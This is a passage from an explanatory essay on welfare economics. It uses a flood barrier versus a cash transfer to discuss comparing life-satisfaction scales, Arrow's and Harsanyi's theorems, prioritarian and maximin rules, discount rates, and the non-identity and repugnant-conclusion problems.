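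*C* = (standard deviation of the gaps) ÷ (largest standard deviation possible)

*C* is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. Among people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average *C* was 0.174 after corrections. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be exactly equal, and very few had a *C* above 0.5. In another test, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then gave their actual height, which produced a *C* of 0.14.

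They then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers. If the scale can be uneven in any way, about 60% of the estimates can change sign, so that something that seemed to improve people's lives seems to worsen them. If the scale is no more uneven than those in the survey, 25% can change sign. Hardly any of the statistically significant results that the papers' conclusions relied on can change sign within that range.

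This is a strong answer to the claim that happiness surveys show nothing. But Kaiser and Lepinteur also found that the relative size of two effects, such as those of unemployment and income, can vary a great deal even across plausible scales. The choice between the barrier and the transfer depends on such a comparison, because both projects raise satisfaction and the public body needs to know which raises it more.

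### Two hundred thousand people in 22 countries

The Global Flourishing Study illustrates these difficulties. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report its first results, from 202,898 people in 22 countries, most of whom answered in 2023. The samples are nationally representative, and the researchers plan to survey the same people every year for five years. The study's main index averages answers to 12 questions, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. The researchers also calculated the index without the two financial questions, which ask how often people worry about bills and about safety, food or housing.

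| Country | Average without money questions | Place out of 22 | Average with money questions | Place out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.47 | 1 | 8.10 | 1 |
| Mexico | 8.19 | 2 | 7.64 | 4 |
| Israel | 8.00 | 4 | 7.87 | 2 |
| India | 7.43 | 12 | 6.87 | 19 |
| United States | 7.18 | 15 | 7.11 | 12 |
| Sweden | 7.04 | 18 | 7.10 | 13 |
| Japan | 5.93 | 22 | 5.89 | 22 |

VanderWeele and colleagues warn against reading the averages as rankings, since translation, how interviewers contacted people, the time of year and how respondents used the scale could all affect them. Japanese respondents' reputed tendency to choose the middle of a scale cannot fully explain Japan's low scores, because Japan also does badly on questions with only two possible answers.

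Policy analysts may care more about how much an event changes people's answers than about a country's average. In the United States, people with jobs scored 1.50 points higher on the index than unemployed people. In Kenya the gap was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Answers in Kenya were almost as spread out as in the United States, with standard deviations of 1.61 and 1.66, so a narrower use of the scale can't explain the difference. Perhaps having a job, or losing one, means something different in the two countries. Neither gap shows what unemployment causes, but applying the British estimate for unemployment to Nairobi would be guesswork, as would relying on predictions for Nairobi from an AI system trained mostly on British and American data.

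### Different ideas of a good life

In the table, India ranks above Sweden when the questions about money are left out and below it when they are included. People's answers and their use of the scale are the same in both rankings, so the order depends on whether freedom from money worries is part of a good life or only a means to one. VanderWeele and colleagues decline to take a side.

People in different cultures may disagree about what happiness is, not just about money. *Interdependent Happiness* (2015), by the Japanese psychologists Hidefumi Hitokoto and Yukiko Uchida, introduced a questionnaire that asks people whether those around them are happy too, and whether they can do what they want without causing trouble for others. Someone who thinks of happiness in this way might score well on the usual questions and badly on these, or the reverse. Tyler VanderWeele told National Geographic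 that Americans in particular are wrong to think complete autonomy will help them flourish. The Global Flourishing Study also asks about balance, inner peace and belonging, but its main index leaves out the well-being of the community, partly because cultures agree less about what a good community is.

These choices affect which countries seem to be doing well. Hong Kong does relatively well on peace and balance in life, and relatively badly on gratitude, love and contentment with relationships. It would therefore look better on an index built around inner calm than on one built around close relationships.

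Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives respects their own standards better than using a fixed list of what makes a life good. But a hermit and a grandmother who both answer 8 out of 10 are succeeding at different things, and we can conclude that their lives are going equally well only if we think satisfaction is all that matters.

Calibration questions can correct for differences in how people use numbers because a circle is equally dark wherever the respondent grew up. Harmony and independence have no such common reference point. A vignette can even make comparisons worse by mixing differences in how people use numbers with differences in what they value. Suppose a vignette describes Maria, who lives alone, far from her parents, and people in South give her life a 4 while people in North give it a 7. The usual correction would assume that people in South use lower numbers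 and raise all their answers. But people in South may use numbers exactly as people in North do and think that Maria's life is going badly.

### How much the barrier's lead depends on the scale

Let *k* be the number of points in North that represent as much welfare as one point in South. If future people use the scale as North does, the barrier's total stays at 8 million. The transfer is worth 1 million in North plus 4 million × *k* in South, so before any discounting it is worth more than the barrier if *k* is above 1.75. If *k* is 2, for example, the transfer is worth 9 million and the barrier 8 million.

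The result also depends on who the future people are. If half of them live in South and use its scale, the barrier is worth 5 million plus 3 million × *k*, and the transfer is worth more only if *k* is more than 4.

If people in South merely answer two points too low out of modesty, *k* is still 1 and the barrier still ranks above the transfer. But South would actually be as well off as North, so a government that gives priority to the worse off would lose its reason for favouring the transfer.

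A *k* of 1.75 is plausible. If everyone in South shared Rosa's habits, it would be 2. Uneven steps could have a similar effect, because South's average is 5 and North's is 7. If each step up to 6 were worth 1.75 times as much as each step above 6, *C* would be about 0.08, half the average in Kaiser and Lepinteur's survey. But they found no common pattern in where people put the wider gaps, and Benjamin and colleagues found that people within a demographic group differed more in their use of scales than the groups did from each other. Individual differences mostly cancel out in an average of 10 million people, so without evidence of a habit that South shares, *k* is probably nearer to 1 than to 2. The public body could check by asking both populations calibration questions before it spends the money.

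It would learn less from them about a disagreement over what matters. Suppose families in South pool their income, and giving the transfer to individuals causes quarrels. Recipients might still report a gain of 0.4 in their own satisfaction but, if asked, report less harmony at home. Multiplying the 0.4 by *k* would not determine how much the quarrels should count.

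## Combining many people's welfare into one ranking

Even if the public body had settled every question about scales, it would still need a *social welfare function* to choose between the barrier and the transfer. This is a rule that turns information about every individual into one ranking of the options for society. Majority voting looks like the simplest such rule, and it doesn't require comparing people's welfare, because a ballot records only which option a voter prefers.

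But majority voting doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose a hospital joins the list of projects, and the public body has a board of three people who rank the projects like this:

| Board member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Transfer | Barrier | Hospital |
| Joel | Barrier | Hospital | Transfer |
| Kemi | Hospital | Transfer | Barrier |

Ines and Kemi prefer the transfer to the barrier. Ines and Joel prefer the barrier to the hospital. Joel and Kemi prefer the hospital to the transfer. Every project loses to another by two votes to one, so the board has no best option. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. Such a cycle lets the chair decide the outcome by choosing the order of the votes. If the board first chooses between two projects and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins.

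Majority votes can easily go in cycles when people disagree about who gets what. *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen's Nobel lecture (1999), mentions the division of a cake among people who each want the biggest slice. Suppose three people are sharing £90, and the first proposal gives them £60, £30 and £0 respectively. The second and third people would vote to replace it with a split of £0, £60 and £30, because both would get more. The first and third would then vote for a split of £30, £0 and £60, and the first and second would vote to return to the original proposal.

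Other disagreements are easier to settle. If the board were voting only on the barrier's height, each member would probably have a favourite and like other heights less the further they were from it. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters with such preferences never produce a cycle, and that the middle voter's favourite wins. But this doesn't help with the choice between North and South, which is much more like dividing the £90.

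### Arrow's theorem

Arrow wondered whether a cleverer rule could avoid the problem. He listed some conditions that a good rule ought to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them in their usual modern form, which in plain words comes to this:

1. *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
2. *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
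3. *Weak Pareto*, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks higher.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the order of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.
5. *Non-dictatorship*: there is nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second. The Borda count, which gives each option points based on its place in each voter's ranking, fails the fourth. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place, three for second and so on, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to last place, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although no voter has changed their mind about whether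 A is better than B. Critics complained that voters could cheat in this way, and Jean-Charles de Borda reportedly replied that his scheme was meant for honest people.

The board's cycle helps to show why the conditions conflict. Call a group *decisive* for one option over another if that option ranks higher whenever everyone in the group prefers it and everyone else prefers the other. By the Pareto condition, the whole population is decisive for every pair. Now look for the smallest group that is decisive for any pair, say for the transfer over the barrier, and suppose it has at least two members. Give one member Ines's ranking, the rest of the group Kemi's, and everyone outside the group Joel's. The whole group prefers the transfer to the barrier, so the transfer must rank higher. That leaves two possibilities for the hospital:

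- The hospital ranks above the barrier. Only the people with Kemi's ranking want this, so by independence they are decisive without the member who shares Ines's ranking.
- The hospital doesn't rank above the barrier. Then it must rank below the transfer, which is above the barrier. Only the member with Ines's ranking wants this, so she is decisive on her own.

Either way, there is a decisive group smaller than the smallest one, which is impossible. So the smallest decisive group has only one member. A few more steps of the same kind show that this person gets her way on every pair of options, which makes her a dictator. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2025) gives a procedure that takes any non-dictatorial rule and finds a set of rankings that leads to a contradiction.

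William Riker, an American political scientist, thought the theorem showed that it makes no sense to say democracies carry out the will of the people. A milder conclusion is that rankings contain too little information. Voters could instead grade each option as "good", "acceptable" or "terrible", and the option with the highest median grade would win. A rule like this can meet all five conditions, suitably adapted. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a result closely related to Arrow's applies if people have very different standards for awarding each grade, which is another form of the problem of people using rating scales differently.

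### What comparisons make possible

Arrow left out comparisons of welfare between people because, like most economists in the 1940s, he thought they were meaningless. Sen showed how much this decision mattered. Suppose Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and someone proposes taking £1,000 from Peter and giving it to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. Now suppose Paul is the rich one. The proposal is much worse, but their preferences are the same, so a rule that works only from people's preferences has to treat the two cases alike. Sen points out that Arrow's conditions, taken together, also stop a rule from using Peter's and Paul's incomes to tell the cases apart.

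Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds when we can measure how strongly each person feels but can't compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. Knowing who is worse off, even without knowing by how much, is enough to avoid this result. A government could then rank options by how well off the worst-off person would be. If it could compare the sizes of different people's gains and losses, it could add them up.

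The comparisons also don't have to be exact. Sen's example is the emperor Nero, who may have enjoyed watching Rome burn. We can be confident that the other Romans lost more than he gained without putting a number on anyone's suffering. The public body may not need an exact figure either. If future people use the scale as North does, the barrier has the larger total unless a point in South is worth more than 1.75 points in North, so the public body needs to know only whether a point in South is worth more than that.

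### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

Once comparisons are possible, a government can choose from many rules. Harsanyi thought that one of them, adding up everybody's welfare, followed from modest assumptions about risk. His *aggregation theorem*, from the 1955 paper in which he also defended comparisons, has three premises:

1. For each person, there is a ranking of risky prospects by how good they are for that person, and this ranking satisfies expected utility theory.
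2. Society's ranking of the same prospects also satisfies expected utility theory.
3. If a prospect is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better for society.

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. A ranking that satisfies it is complete, has no cycles, and never places one outcome infinitely above another. If someone prefers prospect A to prospect B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and any third prospect C to a coin toss between B and C. Whenever a ranking meets these requirements, one can give every outcome a number, called its *utility*, so that the better prospect is always the one with the higher average utility, weighted by probability.

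Harsanyi proved that if all three premises are true, society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u*₁ is the first person's utility, and the weight *a*₁ is a positive number.

A case with two people shows why the premises rule out anything else. Suppose a government cares about equality, so it prefers giving both people a utility of 5 to giving one of them 10 and the other nothing. A coin toss would instead give one of them 10.2 and the other nothing. Both people prefer the toss because it gives each an average utility of 5.1, so by the third premise it is better for society. But the government still prefers giving both people 5 to either result of the toss, so by the second premise it must also prefer that to the toss itself. It has to give up either its concern for equality or one of the premises.

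Some philosophers would give up the third premise. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2013), Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that people's agreement to a gamble counts for little when they agree only because they don't know who will lose. The government knows that somebody will end up with nothing and would object if she knew she was the one. This seems a good reason to hesitate before treating unanimous support for a gamble as decisive. People can also agree by accident, as when those in North support the barrier because they expect floods, while those in South support it because they expect none and want the road along the top. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* notes that Harsanyi's theorem applies only when the probabilities are objective or people agree about them.

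### A sum of what?

Harsanyi's utilities come from people's rankings of gambles, and it isn't obvious that they measure welfare. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a life she would rate at 4 and a coin toss between lives she would rate at 3 and 6. Harsanyi's scale puts the life rated 4 halfway between the other two. That could be because going from 3 to 4 improves her life as much as going from 4 to 6, or because her ratings measure her welfare correctly and she dislikes risk.

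Sen objected that Harsanyi had not ruled out explanations like the second. The economist John Weymark then stated the objection formally. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) writes that Harsanyi needed numbers that measure the size of welfare differences, but expected utility theory supplied only a ranking. Other numbers can represent that ranking, and the usual reason for choosing Harsanyi's is that they simplify calculations about gambles.

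The woman chooses exactly as she would if her utility were −1/*w*, where *w* is her own rating of her welfare. If everyone were like her, Harsanyi's sum would be a sum of −1/*w*. That sum gives extra weight to people with low ratings, so the theorem would support the kind of rule that many people think it refutes.

Harsanyi thought Sen was proposing to add up utilities while refusing to call them welfare, and dismissed this as a "camouflage operation". Hilary Greaves offers a better defence of Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "welfare" and "happiness" had no exact numerical meaning. On her view, there was no fact about whether one improvement in a life was exactly twice as large as another, so Harsanyi was free to use gambles to make the idea precise, and his dispute with Sen is only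 about words.

Greaves may be right that Harsanyi made no mistake. But the theorem doesn't justify adding up the scores a government collects from life satisfaction surveys. To apply the theorem, the government would first have to learn how people choose between risky prospects for their own lives, which those surveys don't measure.

Greaves also accepts the criticism that the theorem allows any positive weights. Gambles can show how one person's gains compare with each other, but not how they compare with somebody else's. If South's weight were twice North's, the ranking of the two projects could change. Equal weights require a way to compare people's welfare and a further premise that everyone counts the same.

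### Diamond's coin

The American economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's paper. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it, and the outcome would be equally good whichever patient received it. A society that follows expected utility theory must be indifferent between giving the kidney to the first patient and tossing a coin, because both outcomes are equally good. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gave the second patient a fair chance.

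John Broome replies in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that Harsanyi's theory can allow for this if we describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair toss is a different outcome from never having had a chance, and it may be a better one. A society can therefore prefer the toss and still satisfy expected utility theory. This saves the second premise, but it raises the question of whether unfair treatment makes the patient's own life go worse. If it does, the sum of welfare can include that harm, but otherwise the sum leaves out something that matters.

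Harsanyi's supporters also point out that after the coin lands in the first patient's favour, the hospital again faces a choice between giving him the kidney and tossing a coin. If a toss is always fairer, the hospital should keep tossing and never operate. Diamond's defenders can answer that the second patient has now had her chance. That is a sensible answer, but it makes the best choice depend on what has already happened as well as what could happen next, and Harsanyi's theory allows for that only if the description of an outcome includes its history.

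### Three families of rules

The *utilitarian* rule is the plain sum of everyone's welfare:

*W* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

It gives a one-point gain the same value whoever receives it. A *prioritarian* rule gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off:

*W* = *f*(*w*₁) + *f*(*w*₂) + … + *f*(*w*ₙ)

The function *f* always rises with welfare, but more slowly at higher levels. Two common choices are the natural logarithm, ln *w*, and −1/*w*. A small gain for someone at welfare level 5 counts 1.4 times as much as the same gain for someone at level 7 if *f* is the logarithm, and nearly twice as much if it is −1/*w*. This prioritarian weighting differs from the Green Book's distributional weights, which allow for money doing more good to poor people. After allowing for that, a prioritarian still gives extra weight to welfare gains for people who are worse off.

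Parfit explained the appeal of such rules in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). Someone who cares about equality for its own sake has to admit that making North as badly off as South would be better in one respect, even though it would help nobody. A prioritarian doesn't have to admit this, because *f* falls whenever anyone's welfare falls.

*Maximin* looks only at the worst-off person:

*W* = the smallest of *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ

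Economists took this rule from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which the American philosopher John Rawls applied it to income and other all-purpose resources rather than welfare. Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know who in society they would turn out to be. Harsanyi had asked much the same question and concluded that they would maximise their average prospects. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 40 million people in our example would expect to gain 0.2 points from the barrier and 0.125 from the transfer. Rawls thought people would instead protect themselves against the worst result, because so much was at stake and they would know so little about their chances.

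The next table shows the rules' results for the two projects if everyone in a group has the group's average satisfaction. The first three rows show the increase in *W*, in millions, and the last shows the score of the worst-off group.

| Rule | Transfer | Barrier | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5 | 8 | Barrier |
| Sum of ln *w* | 0.91 | 1.12 | Barrier |
| Sum of −1/*w* | 0.168 | 0.157 | Transfer |
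| Maximin | 5.4 | 5.0 | Transfer |

The figures in the second row are the changes in the natural logarithm of each person's score, added up across everyone. The transfer raises South's score from 5 to 5.4, which adds 0.077 per person, and North's from 7 to 7.1, which adds 0.014. With 10 million people in each place, the total is 0.91 million. The barrier adds 0.028 for each person in North and 0.042 for each of the 20 million future people, for a total of 1.12 million.

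Which project a government should choose therefore depends on how strongly it favours the worse off. The transfer ranks above the barrier once a small gain for someone at 5 counts about 1.8 times as much as the same gain for someone at 7. A survey of the 40 million people's satisfaction could not show whether the right number is 1.4 or 2, because choosing the number is a judgement about fairness.

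The prioritarian results also depend on which score counts as zero. Subtracting the same amount from everyone's score doesn't change how the plain sum ranks the options, but it makes South relatively worse off when *f* is the logarithm. If zero welfare were at 3 on the survey scale, the transfer would win by 2.07 to 1.93. If it were at 1, the score the Treasury assumes for a life as bad as death, the barrier would still win. Both formulas also give infinite weight to helping someone whose score is zero, so an analyst would have to adjust them before using them on real survey answers.

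Maximin avoids that problem but has a worse one. It would rank the transfer first even if South gained only a thousandth of a point, however much 30 million other people lost without the barrier. The ranking also depends on whether maximin compares regional averages or individuals. If the worst-off person in South rates her life at 1 and the transfer never reaches her, the two projects tie when individuals are compared.

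The sums in the table take a few minutes by hand, so more computing power wouldn't settle which rule to use. Even precise data on every person's welfare would let an AI system fill in all four rows but would not give it a basis for choosing one. The system could usefully show a government where the rules disagree and how much priority to the worse off would change the result, but somebody would still have to decide how much priority is right.

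### Where a single ranking runs out

All these rules except maximin assume that a large enough benefit to some people can justify a loss to others. Maximin never lets the worst off lose for the sake of anyone better off. Rawls complained that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons," an objection philosophers call the *separateness of persons*. A man who has a painful operation to avoid worse pain later gets the benefit himself, but when the public body builds the barrier instead of paying the transfer, nobody in South gets anything in return.

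Utilitarians answer that they know people are separate. They add up welfare because they think everybody's matters equally, and because almost any policy leaves somebody worse off than some alternative would. That is a fair reply to anyone who objects to all trade-offs, but it is less convincing when a rule lets many tiny benefits outweigh one person's agony. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives an example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A man is suffering severe electric shocks in a television station, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. With enough viewers, the plain sum of welfare is higher if he is left there until the match ends. The same is true of a prioritarian sum, though it takes a larger audience.

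One alternative is to compare people's claims one at a time instead of adding them. The strongest claim in our example belongs to someone in South, who is worse off than anyone else and stands to gain 0.4 points. Nobody gains more than 0.3 from the barrier, so this method favors the transfer. But it ignores how many people have each claim. A rescuer who followed it strictly would save one person from losing both legs rather than a thousand people from losing one leg each.

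Rights can also block a trade-off. Suppose the barrier would run through a village of 800 people who refuse to leave, and each would lose three points for a year if evicted. Their total loss is 2,400 points, which hardly affects the barrier's 8 million. Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that rights limit what anyone may do to people and are not one more item to weigh against the benefits. On that view, the villagers may refuse even if the sum is correct. Many people take a middle position, in which a right gives way when enough is at stake, and most governments do force people to sell land for public works. Someone still has to decide how much is enough, because adding up welfare doesn't determine that threshold.

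Rights can even conflict with the harmless-looking idea that society should prefer whatever everyone prefers. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen imagined a prudish man, a less prudish one and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than see it go unread. If each man decides for himself whether to read it, the prude doesn't and the other man does. But both would prefer that the prude read it instead. A ranking that respects both men's rights and their shared preference has to go round in a circle, as the board did.

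Finally, some goods may not fit on one scale. Suppose the barrier would destroy an ancient burial ground, and the board, after thinking hard, can't say that saving it is better or worse than building the barrier. If the two options were equally good, a slightly better barrier, with a few thousand more points of welfare, should win. But the board may be just as unable to choose even then. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz takes this pattern as a sign that two options are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

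The board may not know the answer, or "better" may be too vague for there to be one. It still has to choose, but people often choose between things they can't rank. If it builds the barrier, an economist could calculate the most it can have thought the burial ground was worth, but that price wouldn't show that the board had weighed the two. Harsanyi's first two premises require a complete ranking in which nothing is infinitely better than anything else, so they rule out both incommensurable goods and goods that no amount of anything else could outweigh. A board that believes in either can still use the sums for the options it can compare, and leave the burial ground out of them.

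## Counting the interests of future generations

Three-quarters of the barrier's 8 million points go to people who will be alive in 50 years. The totals so far include those points in full, but most governments *discount* later benefits, reducing them by a percentage for each year of delay. At 1.5% a year, the 6 million future points shrink to 6 million ÷ 1.015⁵⁰, or 2.85 million. The barrier's total then falls to 4.85 million, below the transfer's 5 million. The two options tie at a rate of about 1.4%, where a point in 50 years counts for half a point today and the barrier's total is also 5 million.

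### Richer people and later people

Many governments base their discount rates on the *Ramsey rule*, which grew out of a 1928 paper on saving by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician:

*r* = *δ* + *μg*

- *r* is the yearly rate for discounting money, or more exactly what people consume.
- *δ* is pure time preference, the part of the rate that applies only because a benefit comes later.
- *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person.
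- *μ* measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If *μ* is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much good from the pound. If it is 2, she gets a quarter as much.

If consumption grows by 2% a year, people will be 2.7 times as rich in 50 years. With *μ* at 1, an extra pound will then do them as much good as 37p does now. The same discount would apply to someone equally rich today, so it isn't a bias against the future. Adding a pure rate of 0.5% a year lowers the 37p to 29p solely because the benefit comes later.

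The British discount rate is 3.5% for the first 30 years of a project. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, divides this into a pure rate of 0.5%, 2% for growth (2% growth with a *μ* of 1), and 1% for catastrophic risk. HM Treasury lowers the rate to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125, and does not count effects beyond that.

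The growth term doesn't belong in the barrier's calculation, because points of life satisfaction already measure welfare, and a tenth of a point isn't worth less when the person who gains it is rich. The Green Book drops the growth term for health for the same reason, which leaves 1.5%, the rate at which the transfer came out ahead. The choice between the projects therefore depends on the pure rate and the allowance for risk. People often confuse the pure rate with the whole discount rate. Quiggin (2006), in *Reviewing the Stern Review again*, complained that a New York Times article implied that a near-zero pure rate meant a near-zero discount rate for money.

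### Whether the date should count

Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from an impartial point of view, the time at which someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines someone leaving broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child. It hardly seems to matter whether this happens next week or in a hundred years.

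Even a low discount rate of 1.5% a year makes one death today count the same as 1,700 deaths 500 years from now. Parfit thought that people who accept such rates usually have some other reason, such as doubt about whether the benefit will arrive. They should then count that doubt directly, because it doesn't grow by the same percentage every year.

One such doubt is that humanity may die out before the benefit arrives. The British economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change used a rate of 0.1% for this, which amounts to a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. If the Green Book's 1% were an extinction risk, the chance would be 63%, which Freeman and Groom find indefensible. They note that 1% is also roughly the share of the British population that dies each year, but those people have successors who can enjoy a hospital or a flood barrier just as well. They would still keep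 the 1%, but because most projects bring the most benefit when people are already prosperous. That doesn't obviously apply to a flood barrier. Without the 1%, the barrier wins by 6.7 million points to 5 million.

Another objection is that a zero rate would require people alive now to sacrifice too much. The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta showed this with a simple economy in which every £100 invested yields £4 a year for ever. With Stern's pure rate of 0.1% and a *μ* of 1, people should reinvest 97.5% of their income, even though their descendants will be far richer. This is a serious problem, but raising the pure rate is a poor solution. A pure rate of 1.5% would still have people reinvest 62.5%, whereas raising *μ* to 2 instead would lower the figure to 49%. A higher *μ* also addresses the objection more directly, because it seems unfair for poor people to give up so much for rich ones.

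That solution doesn't work if future people are no richer. Freeman and Groom point out that with a zero pure rate and no growth, an official should be indifferent between a hospital now and the same hospital in 1,000 years. Many people would find that absurd. But a small pure rate also produces a strange result, since at 0.5% one hospital today is worth about as much as two in 140 years.

Some philosophers think people may favour those close to them, as a parent feeds her own child before a stranger's. Kenneth Arrow used this argument to defend a positive pure rate of time preference, quoting Rabbi Hillel: "If I am not for myself, then who is for me?" Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, criticised Stern for ignoring this tradition. They trace it to David Hume and think it probably matches public attitudes around the world.

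This may justify some priority for the living, but a constant yearly discount rate is an odd way to express it. Family ties fade over a few generations, after which everyone is equally a stranger. Yet at a rate of 1.5%, people 300 years away count for less than a quarter as much as people 200 years away.

### Stern, Nordhaus and the surveys

Stern added growth of 1.3% to his pure rate to get a discount rate of 1.4%, and he called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, an American economist who built one of the first models to link the climate and the economy, used a pure rate of 1.5% and a *μ* of 2. With growth of about 2%, his discount rate was 5.5%, and he recommended modest cuts that would deepen over time.

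Preventing £100 of damage a century from now is worth £25 today at Stern's rate and 47p at Nordhaus's, about a fiftieth as much. The difference in pure rates accounts for a factor of four, and the difference in growth terms accounts for the remaining factor of thirteen. So the dispute was at least as much about how rich later people will be, and how much that matters, as about impatience.

Nordhaus chose values that made his model match the returns investors actually get. He compared himself to a marine biologist, who can describe what sea creatures eat without approving of it. Freeman and Groom reply that market prices may give unborn people less say than a government would want. But Nordhaus has a good argument for using market returns. At 5.5% a year, a pound grows to £211 in a century, so a fund could leave future people better off than a project that returns less, but only if every government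 for a hundred years leaves the fund alone.

*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 experts on what rates they would recommend. For the pure rate, the average answer was 1.1%, the median 0.5% and the most common answer zero. For the whole discount rate, answers ranged from 0 to 10%, but more than three-quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable. Most of the experts didn't use the simple Ramsey rule to reach their answers.

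A later survey, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found that philosophers also supported 2%, and that their median pure rate was zero. That survey had only 29 participants, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. In Freeman and Groom's survey in early 2026, the median pure rate was 0.5% among the 68 people who suggested values and 0.1% among the nine they had picked out as specialists.

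| Pure rate | Who used or recommended it | Future gain, in millions | Barrier's total, in millions | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Median philosopher | 6.00 | 8.00 | Barrier |
| 0.1% | Stern | 5.71 | 7.71 | Barrier |
| 0.5% | Median economist, Green Book | 4.68 | 6.68 | Barrier |
| 1.1% | Average of economists | 3.47 | 5.47 | Barrier |
| 1.5% | Nordhaus in 2007 | 2.85 | 4.85 | Transfer |

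Nordhaus has since lowered his pure rate to 1% in the 2023 version of his model, which would favor the barrier. Non-experts may be less patient than experts. Most surveys that ask people to choose on behalf of society find pure rates of about 1% or less, but a 2026 study that Freeman and Groom cite found about 4%, which strongly favors the transfer.

Freeman and Groom recommend keeping the pure rate at 0.5% but lowering the overall rate to 3%. The main reason is a new allowance for rare economic disasters, which could leave later people poorer and make benefits worth more to them. They would also abolish the special rate for health. Officials would convert each year's health gains into pounds, at a price that rises with incomes, and discount them at the same rate as other benefits. If officials treated life satisfaction the same way and the price of a point rose by 2% a year, the barrier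 would win by 6.1 million to 5 million. If it rose by 1.5%, the barrier would win by only 5.2 million to 5 million.

### People who would not otherwise exist

All these sums assume that the same people will exist with or without the barrier, and that they will be 0.3 points better off with it. But building it would bring in workers, move families and change when couples meet and have children. A child conceived a month later is a different child, so after 50 years many of the people alive would never have existed if the barrier hadn't been built.

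Suppose the public body chooses the transfer, and a man in 2076 rates his life in a flood-prone town at 7. He can't complain that the barrier would have raised that to 7.3, because if the body had built it, he wouldn't have existed and somebody else would be living in his town. As long as his life is worth living, the choice hasn't made him worse off. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*.

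Some people conclude that an outcome that is worse for nobody isn't worse. On that view, if a share *s* of the future people would exist either way, the barrier would be worth 2 million points plus 6 million × *s*, before discounting, and the transfer would win if *s* were below half. The view is hard to accept, because a government could excuse almost any neglect of the distant future by pointing out that it had also changed who was alive.

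Parfit thought that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse, even if they are different people. On this view, the barrier gets its full 6 million points. Other philosophers say that a policy can wrong someone without making him worse off, for instance by leaving him without clean water. That helps explain the wrong done to a man whose life is a 2, but not why a 7 is worse than a 7.3.

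### Different numbers of people

Parfit's principle doesn't apply when the number of people changes too. Suppose the barrier made so much land habitable that 30 million future people lived there with an average satisfaction of 6, instead of 20 million with an average of 7. On the *average view*, the smaller population is better because its average satisfaction is higher.

On the *total view*, the answer depends on which score is neutral, or neither good nor bad for the person living at that level. If the neutral score is 1, the larger population has 30 million × 5, or 150 million points, and the smaller one has 20 million × 6, or 120 million. The totals are equal if the neutral score is 4, and above that the smaller population has the higher total. The Treasury's guess about which score is as bad as death could therefore affect conclusions about how many people there should be.

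Both views have implications that most people reject. From here on, zero stands for a neutral life. If everybody alive were in agony at −5, creating more people at −4 would be an improvement on the average view. The total view avoids that result but leads to what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*. Ten billion people with wonderful lives at 8 have a total of 80 billion points. A trillion people at 0.1 have 100 billion, so their world is better on the total view, even though their lives are, in Parfit's words, "barely worth living" (quoted in Arrhenius 2013, *Repugnant Conclusion*).

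This conclusion is hard to avoid, even for someone who has never thought of adding up welfare. Adding 990 billion people at 0.1 to a world of ten billion at 8, without affecting the first group, doesn't seem to make the world worse, because the newcomers' lives are worth living and nobody has lost anything. A world of a trillion people all at 0.2 seems better than this enlarged world, because it has more total welfare (200 billion points against 179 billion), a higher average and perfect equality. So a trillion people at 0.2 are at least as good as ten billion at 8.

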